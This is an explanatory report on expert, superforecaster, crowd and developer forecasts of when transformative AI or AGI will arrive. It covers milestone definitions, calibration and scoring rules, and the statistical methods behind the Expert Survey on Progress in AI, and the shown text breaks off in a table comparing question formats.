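# When will transformative AI arrive? Expert forecasts, their calibration, and how they compare with developers' own estimates

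## What exactly is being forecast, and what makes such a forecast good?

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do most of the work people do, or will change society as deeply as industrialisation did. AI researchers, practised forecasters, online crowds and AI companies all publish them, usually as a year with a probability attached. These years vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November 2026, estimates that AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027. The two estimates concern different events, so disagreement explains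 only part of the 89-year gap.

### The milestones

Transformative AI is the loosest target. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgment, and added a longer version that a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

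- it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- it can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages;
- it is itself the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Karnofsky intended "transformative AI" to include systems that fall short of human-level AI. A system that greatly sped up science would count even if it could not cook a meal.

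The word "transformative" still covers changes of very different sizes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them ambiguous. They point out that nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but had no comparable effect across the economy. Electricity spread through nearly every industry. The industrial revolution did more than either, since it began the self-sustaining growth that continues today. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity is therefore predicting a much smaller change than Karnofsky's transition.

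Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but there is little agreement on the definition beyond that. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, treat AGI as a family of concepts. Their own definition requires human-level performance at most economically valuable work. Other definitions they list require a well-educated adult's range of mental abilities, or the independent pursuit of complex goals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers one round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives a much tighter definition. It requires a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation,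 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used two other milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues worded it, is reached when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than people. Respondents placed the two milestones 69 years apart, although the definitions sound nearly equivalent. An older survey defined HLMI as machines being able to do only most professions, at the level of a typical human, so HLMI forecasts from different surveys may not refer to the same milestone.

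Recent forecasts often predict narrower milestones. Lifland and colleagues use "Superhuman AI Researcher" for roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with its AI alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. Their "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

### Capability, deployment and social change

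Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to group together as "arrival". A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products and workflows. Social change begins when the effects show up in productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

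The lag between these events can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. That lag may be a poor guide to AI, though, because software spreads faster than wiring. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves.

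HLMI and FAOL depend only on what AI can do, and Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". LEAP's AGI must be on sale, so a system that its developer keeps in-house does not count. Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's short definition, is a social change that people might recognise only in hindsight. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including when AI research no longer involves humans and when human decisions no longer alter the outcome.

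Two groups can also disagree far more about what AI will be able to do than about what would follow for jobs, as *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey of US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. The staff expected much faster progress. But in both groups, workers who thought AI would do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

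### Reading an arrival-date distribution

A careful forecaster spreads her probability over many years instead of naming one. This produces an arrival-date distribution, a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that survey organisers usually present their results in this cumulative form. Here is an invented example.

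| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 25% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2055 | 75% |
| 2080 | 90% |
| 2100 | 93% |

The median year is 2040, when the curve reaches 50%. The 10% point is 2028 and the 90% point is 2080, so the 80% interval is 52 years wide. Subtracting one row from another gives the chance of arrival between two years, such as 25% for 2033 to 2040. The remaining 7% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

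The year "2040" alone leaves out most of what this forecaster believes, who also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 10% chance that it will not have arrived by 2080. Real forecasts are just as broad. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Some published medians carry a condition as well. LEAP's experts gave AGI a median year of 2050, on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, and they put the chance of that at 80%. Without the assumption, the probability by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the unconditional median falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it multiplies two separate medians.)

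### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated when her probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration is valuable, but it is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

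Forecaster B gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of the days and a 10% chance on the rest. It rains on 90% of the days in the first group and 10% of the days in the second. B is as well calibrated as A but far more informative, because B's forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, a quality statisticians call resolution. Accuracy, the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, depends on both calibration and resolution, and a scoring rule measures it.

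The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If B says 90% and it rains, the score is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the day stays dry, it is 0.9² = 0.81. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For B's 90% forecast, it is 0.11 if it rains and 2.30 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores, though *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) reverses the signs so that higher is better. Another forecaster, C, picks out the same days as B but says 100% and 0%.

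| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% every day | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 90% on a quarter of days, 10% on the rest | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| C | 100% on that quarter, 0% on the rest | 0.10 | infinite |

Splitting the average Brier score into parts shows where each forecaster gains or loses. With its signs reversed, MacKay's formula gives the score as uncertainty minus resolution plus miscalibration. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for everyone. A has no resolution and no miscalibration, so A's score is 0.21. Resolution lowers B's score by 0.12. It lowers C's score by the same amount, but miscalibration from overconfidence adds 0.01.

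The logarithmic score penalises C's overconfidence infinitely, because C gave zero probability to things that happened. MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and has nothing left to bet. The choice of scoring rule therefore matters most for forecasters who give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Of the two best-known public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

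Both rules suit the job because a forecaster expects her best score only when she states what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such rules strictly proper. If she believes the probability is p and states q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so her expected score is lowest there. The expected logarithmic score, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also lowest at q = p.

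Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if she states 70% and 0.25 if she inflates it to 90%. If the organisers had used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would expect 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate.

MacKay warns that rewarding only the winner can bring the exaggeration back, because people in second and third place then have reason to state bolder probabilities than they hold. He also warns against comparing scores across different sets of questions. A forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25 where it rains on half the days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, with no difference in skill. AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders have seldom answered the same questions,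 so their raw scores cannot be used to rank them against each other.

### Intervals

Many AI forecasts give a range for a quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue. These forecasts can be checked by their coverage, which is the share of ranges that contain the true value. 90% intervals should contain it nine times in ten. If they contain it only six times in ten, the intervals were too narrow or were consistently too high or too low. Misses on both sides suggest overconfidence, while a run of results above the upper bound suggests that the forecaster expected too little progress.

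Forecasters can achieve good coverage, like good calibration, without providing useful information. Nine absurdly wide intervals and one absurdly narrow one will cover about 90% of outcomes, so width matters too. Small samples also mislead. If the questions are independent, a forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will still capture seven or fewer out of ten outcomes about 7% of the time. AI questions are rarely independent. One burst of progress can push a dozen benchmarks past their upper bounds together, which is closer to one mistake than to twelve.

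### An event that happens once

None of these checks can yet be used to judge a forecast arrival date. Calibration is measured across many forecasts with known outcomes, and each milestone arrives at most once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts first among the obstacles to judging AGI predictions. Even a milestone's arrival would provide only limited evidence. If HLMI came in 2035, forecasters with medians of 2030 and 2045 could both fairly say that their forecasts had allowed for it.

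Waiting does show which extreme forecasts were wrong. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2027, anyone who gave that deadline 90% gets a Brier score of 0.81, while the surveyed researchers, who gave it 10%, get 0.01 (lower is better). But most published forecasts give modest probabilities for the next few years, so their scores will take a long time to differ much.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 past predictions of AI's arrival, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. The remaining option is to score forecasters on shorter-term questions that have resolved, such as a benchmark result by the end of a given year, though good calibration on those questions does not guarantee it on arrival dates.

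Four groups have left enough forecasts to compare:

- **AI researchers** answer large surveys, above all the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which has run since 2016 and whose newest results appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*; they know the technology, but Grace and colleagues caution that they are not experts in forecasting it.
- **Superforecasters** earned the name through top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and few of them have a technical background in AI.
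- **Platform crowds** are the users of sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, which pool many people's estimates through scoring rules or market prices.
- **Insiders** lead or work for the companies that train the most capable models, so they may see systems before the public does, and they often have a financial stake in what people expect of them.

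## How does a survey of AI researchers become a curve of arrival dates?

Researchers who answer the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) give only three numbers for each milestone, and the organisers combine hundreds or thousands of these responses into one distribution of arrival dates. To do that, they must decide whom to invite, which answers to discard, how to fit a curve to each person's three numbers and how to combine differing answers. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that some of these choices move the resulting dates by decades, while others hardly change them.

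### Who answers

The organisers choose AI researchers by where they have published. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people (15%) responded. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered only NeurIPS and ICML and had 352 and 738 respondents, respectively. The 2024 survey had 1,580, according to AI Impacts.

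Adding four venues could have shifted the results even if nobody had changed their mind, but it seems not to have. Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found this group's opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The selection rule does leave out people who build AI systems without publishing, however senior they are.

To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the organisers offered $50 to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also tried to raise the rate by announcing the survey in advance and sending at least four reminders. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions would not affect whether they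 took part.

The survey's organisers got no answer from 85% of the people they reached. If those people expect AI much sooner or much later than the respondents do, the results are biased, and surveying more people who are willing to answer would not fix that. The organisers could not find out what the non-responders thought, so they looked up public information about them instead. They compared random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders by gender, region, career stage, citations and employer.

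| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the base rate |
|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% |
| Women | 66% |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% |
| Researchers in Asia | 84% |

Under-representing a group distorts the survey's dates only if its members expect different dates. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but region did. Respondents who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the shortage of Asian respondents probably makes the survey's dates slightly too late.

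### The objections about self-selection

Critics have worried more about whether respondents' opinions are representative than about whether their demographics are. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered them in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. Most of the objections she addresses concern the questions about human extinction, but self-selection could also distort arrival dates, because people who think advanced AI is close may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it.

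Few people who started the 2023 survey quit partway, which is evidence against the suspicion that sceptics begin it, find the questions absurd and leave. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, was answered by 90% of those who saw it. The organisers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, so only 1,714 people's answers went into the HLMI forecast and 774 people's into the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), the version of the question about occupations. Some critics mistook the small numbers on individual questions for skipping.

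Sceptics might never start the survey because they recognise the organisers or guess the content. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and they can see at most three pages before the survey requires an answer. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

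Enthusiasts could also be over-represented, and Grace thinks that people who work on AI safety probably are. But only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, which is too few to change the average much. The published curve reaches 50% in 2047. Even if all of these people had put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 100%, removing them would lower the average only to about 46%.

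Grace also defends the response rate as normal for a survey of its size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers of similar size had a response rate of 4%. This defence is less reassuring than her other points, since a normal response rate only means that other surveys have the same problem.

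Grace accepts that some researchers refuse because of their views. In 2024 the organisers gave people who declined a link to explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle the matter. Grace suggests a better test: pay some invitees much more than $50 and see how the answers change. Until someone runs it, the evidence makes a large bias from AI-safety enthusiasts unlikely, but we can conclude much less from it about researchers who were too busy, a group that may include many of the industry researchers who didn't respond.

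### Three points per person

The organisers randomly assign each respondent to one of two question formats for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents state how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they state the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a mistake from an early survey that the organisers have kept for consistency.) Both formats produce three pairs of a year and a probability, which are points on the respondent's arrival-date distribution. The formats are meant to be interchangeable, but fixed-years questions produce later dates.

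Some answers make no sense as given. A few people typed a calendar year such as 2033 where the question asked for a number of years, and the organisers converted it to 10. Others gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because a milestone, once reached, stays reached. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 such answers. They also discarded 117 answers whose three probabilities added up to 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Those people had probably misread the question as asking them to split 100% among three periods. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, the exclusions came to roughly 8% of the 17,793 sets of answers.

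Answers such as "never" and "infinity" stayed in. The organisers recorded them as 100,000,000 years.

The organisers estimate a complete curve for each person, from which they can read off a probability for any year. They could report the raw answers to a single question in a single format, but the curves let them combine formats, since half the respondents gave probabilities for set years and the other half gave years for set probabilities. The curves also help them compare surveys, because "within 20 years" meant 2042 in the 2022 survey and 2043 in the 2023 survey.

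### Drawing a curve through the points

Grace and colleagues model each person's forecast as a gamma distribution. Its probability density t years after the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where θ stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis and k changes its shape. The cumulative distribution, F(t), is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. It starts at zero on the day of the survey and approaches 100% as t grows, so it doesn't naturally represent the view that the milestone may never arrive.

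A computer then searches for the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the person's three points. "Closest" here means least squares. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer minimises

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, k and θ, so it can generally pass through two of a respondent's three points. Those two points fix k and θ, and the curve then misses the third point unless all three happen to lie on the same gamma curve.

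A hypothetical respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 200 years. A gamma curve with k of about 1.5 and θ of about 17 years matches her first two answers, but it puts the chance of a wait longer than 200 years at less than one in 10,000, when she put it at 10%. Least squares still selects this curve because the miss at year 200 adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the total squared error. Any gamma curve that comes much closer to her third answer adds more error on the first two than it removes on the third.

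Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. Where the gamma distribution could not fit all three points, least squares tended to match two and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which raises the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. The typical fit was acceptable, but he informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

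He recommends replacing least squares with the log loss, which for each point is

−[p ln F(t) + (1 − p) ln(1 − F(t))].

Like the logarithmic score for forecasters, this penalty grows without limit as the curve's probability approaches 0% or 100% where the respondent was unsure. Minimizing it for the invented respondent gives a gamma curve that passes through roughly 17%, 38% and 93% instead of her 10%, 50% and 90%. All three points are now somewhat wrong, but none is absurd. The log loss cannot bring the curve closer to her answers because the curve still has only two adjustable numbers.

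Interpolation avoids the conflict by using a more flexible curve that passes exactly through every point. Adamczewski built a family of such curves and used it for his main results. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check his work. An interpolated curve still contains guesses. If a respondent gives only her 10%, 50% and 90% years, the analyst has to choose the curve's shape after the 90% year, including when it reaches 99%.

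The choice of fit makes almost no difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski got nearly the same result whether he used least squares or log loss, and whether he fitted the gamma distribution, two other standard families or his own flexible curves. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweigh the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The fit matters more for anyone quoting a particular researcher's curve, because that curve may contradict what the researcher said.

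### Merging people who disagree

Suppose three people give probabilities of 5%, 20% and 95% that HLMI will arrive by the same year. The mean is 40% and the median is 20%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1/19, 1/4 and 19. Their product is 1/4, and its cube root is 0.63, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63/1.63, or 39%. This is close to the ordinary mean, but the gap between the two grows quickly when the lowest answer changes.

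| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 95% | 40% | 20% | 39% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 95% | 38% | 20% | 14% |
| 0%, 20%, 95% | 38% | 20% | 0% |

Changing one person's answer from 5% to 0.1% barely changes the mean, although the second answer is a far stronger claim. Averaging the odds is more sensitive to such claims, which is an advantage if the person has good reasons for her confidence and a drawback if she is overconfident. With this method, a single answer of 0% or 100% also becomes the group's result, whatever everyone else answers. Many ESPAI respondents give one of those answers, so Adamczewski could not apply the method to the raw survey data.

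One fix is to cap extreme answers, for example by treating everything below 1% as 1% and everything above 99% as 99%. The result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the caps. Adamczewski found that with caps at about 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds roughly matches the ordinary mean. He considers caps that tight hard to defend when respondents were explicitly asked for the years by which they put the chance of arrival at 10% and 90%.

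For each future year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of the probabilities from all the individual curves, and these means form the published curve. This amounts to picking a respondent at random and adopting her beliefs.

An analyst could instead average the years people give for a fixed probability, but this fails when a few answers are enormous. If three people answer 10 years, 30 years and "never" for a 50% chance, and "never" is recorded as 100,000,000 years, their average is about 33 million years. In the real data, among people who gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Roughly 390 people were asked that question in that format, so three answers of "never" would be enough to produce such a mean.

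Averaging probabilities limits the effect of extreme answers, because a person who says "never" contributes close to 0% for every year. One such person in a thousand lowers the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But if a fifth of respondents put a milestone many centuries away, the average curve cannot rise above 80% until their curves start to rise.

The median avoids both problems, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. A person gives the milestone at least a 50% chance by 2060 if and only if her forecast reaches 50% in 2060 or earlier, so a majority on one measure is also a majority on the other. However, the median ignores how far the other answers are from the middle. In the table above, it stays at 20% whatever the lowest respondent says, and it would still be 20% if the highest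 respondent answered 25% instead of 95%.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean and flexible curves instead of gamma curves, and he pooled forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) with forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL). His table compares the results with those from the original method.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
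|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculated FAOL median is six years earlier than the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's settings barely change the median year for either milestone taken separately. The 2073 figure therefore comes mainly from pooling the milestones, which produces a date between their two medians.

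Using the median instead of the mean mostly changes the ends of the curve. In every case he plotted, the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, because a minority who expect rapid progress raises the mean in the early years and a minority who expect none for centuries lowers it later. FAOL shows this most clearly. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gives very low probabilities, while a few people give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most people are almost certain that FAOL will have arrived, but the remaining doubters keep the mean well below the median. The year 2843 in the table reflects those doubters much more than any typical view of when automation will be nearly complete.

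Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, and says he chose it for convenience. He is moderately confident about pooling HLMI and FAOL, because they look to him like two wordings of one question and readers tend to pick whichever date they prefer. He checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

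There is a reasonable case against pooling. Grace and colleagues point out that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable, and that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. If people understood the two questions differently, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't answer either one. Adamczewski replies that the published curves already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ systematically, so anyone who objects to all such merging should reject those curves too. His point is fair, but it supports showing the separate results as much as giving a single number. He wants the separate results to remain available, and would rather people quote a range, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than any one year.

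### Sampling error and disagreement

In the published charts, the shaded band around the average curve, labelled "95% confidence interval", shows how precisely the survey has measured the average. Readers can easily mistake it for the range within which 95% of researchers' forecasts fall. The organisers compute the band by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing respondents, allowing repeats, recalculate the average curve, and do this many times. The band contains the middle 95% of the recalculated averages.

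This band shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. Suppose that individual probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The average would be uncertain by about 3.2 points either way with the 461 people who answered the HLMI question in 2022, and by about 1.7 points with the 1,714 who answered in 2023. The 2023 band is thinner, and Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this is due to the larger sample, not to convergence in respondents' predictions. The calculation also treats the respondents as a random draw from the field, so the band makes no allowance for the 85% who did not reply.

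The spread of individual answers is far wider. Adamczewski reports the 15th and 85th percentiles of the raw answers, which enclose the middle 70%.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Probability of HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 |

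In his own chart, Adamczewski replaced the confidence band with a shaded area showing the middle half of individual curves. He first tried shading the middle 95%, but that covered almost the entire plot. On the pooled question, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%.

Some of the pooled spread comes from respondents answering differently worded questions. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable instead of divided. But wording cannot explain the spread within each row of the table above, since everyone in a row answered the same question. Two researchers answering the same question could easily differ by 70 percentage points in their probabilities for the next 20 years.

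Few AI researchers seem to think they disagree a lot with their peers about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about this, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

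## What dates have researchers given, and how much does the wording move them?

AI researchers have been forecasting the arrival of human-level AI in surveys for more than a decade. The pooled medians range from 2040 to 2164. Researchers changed their minds over that period, but much of the spread comes from differences in the survey questions.

### The series since 2012

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The 170 who answered gave a median of 2040 for machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and the most-cited authors among them gave a median of 2050.

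Since it began in 2016, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) has used two stricter milestones: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Katja Grace and her co-authors reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

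| Survey | Answers | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, at a typical human's level | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 259 | HLMI | 2061 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 97 | FAOL | 2138 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 in the whole survey | Every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 461 | HLMI | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 202 | FAOL | 2164 |
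| ESPAI 2023 | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 774 | FAOL | 2116 |

Müller and Bostrom asked different people about an easier milestone, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 at the top of the table is not evidence that researchers grew more pessimistic.

ESPAI kept its questions the same, so its rounds are easier to compare. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved only about two years earlier. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the first announcement of the 2022 results by the organisers, AI Impacts, put the wait for HLMI at 37 years, down from 45 in 2016, but six years of that drop were the time that had passed between the surveys.

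In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT came out, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the change, using only people who had answered in the same question format and setting aside the most extreme answers. The average answer had fallen by about 12 years for HLMI (confidence interval 8 to 17) and by 38 years for FAOL (13 to 62). The publication venues added in 2023 cannot account for the shift either, because researchers from the old and new venues differed by only about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL.

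The 48-year drop in the FAOL date starts from the 2022 survey, whose date was unusually late and based on 202 answers. Measured from the 2016 survey, the drop is 22 years. The unprocessed answers show a similar drop. The median respondent in 2016 expected a 50% chance of FAOL after 100 years. In 2023 the median among people who answered in that format was 70 years, which is 23 years earlier on the calendar.

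Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. Compared with 2016, researchers in 2023 thought HLMI more likely by mid-century but slightly less likely by the mid-2020s.

The newest survey round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which implies that dates moved earlier again, but its summary gives no median year for either milestone. The respondents answered two years ago, before seeing what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

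### Tasks and occupations

In all three survey rounds with published medians, the median date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was more than sixty years after the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A consistent forecaster should expect FAOL at about the same time as HLMI, or even before it, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in a surgeon's job, and it is hard to see what would stop someone from building a machine that does the whole job.

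The conflict also appears in forecasts for single occupations. In 2023, the pooled answers put HLMI earlier than the automation of surgeons and AI researchers. Taken literally, these dates mean that machines would outperform people at every task before they could do either job.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but besides the definitions, they point to two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for delays from wars, collapses or bans.

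That instruction is unlikely to explain much. If the two milestones were the same event and only the instruction differed, the chance of FAOL by 2047 would be at least 50% (the chance of HLMI by that year) multiplied by the chance that science avoids a major disruption. But in Adamczewski's recalculation, the chance of FAOL does not reach even 20% until 2051. To get a figure that low, researchers would need to expect, very roughly, a 60% chance of a major disruption to science within 24 years.

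The other difference is what people had been thinking about just before they answered. Those who got the FAOL question first estimated when machines could take over from truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The organisers then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to go, and to date that too. Only after this did they give a date for all occupations. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job on earth to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of tasks in general. (The jobs they named most often were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many respondents were thinking of work close to their own.)

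If this explanation is right, the later date is somewhat more credible. Both milestones depend on the last and hardest case, and people who had to think of a hard case may have taken the word "every" more seriously. But a long run of questions about obstacles can also make people overrate those obstacles. No one has tested the explanation by putting the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question.

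The organisers also produced a third estimate by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Extending each area's progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years to human level, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This probably overstates the wait in each area, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time there. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, human-level performance in most research areas is a much lower bar than human-level performance at everything, so the estimate only weakly supports the earlier HLMI date.

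### Years or probabilities

The organisers randomly assign half of the respondents to name years for set probabilities and the other half to give probabilities for set periods. Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed 2023 answers show that the two halves don't agree closely, as they should under random assignment if the wording made no difference.

| Milestone | Format | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
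| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 years, 90% in 50 years |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
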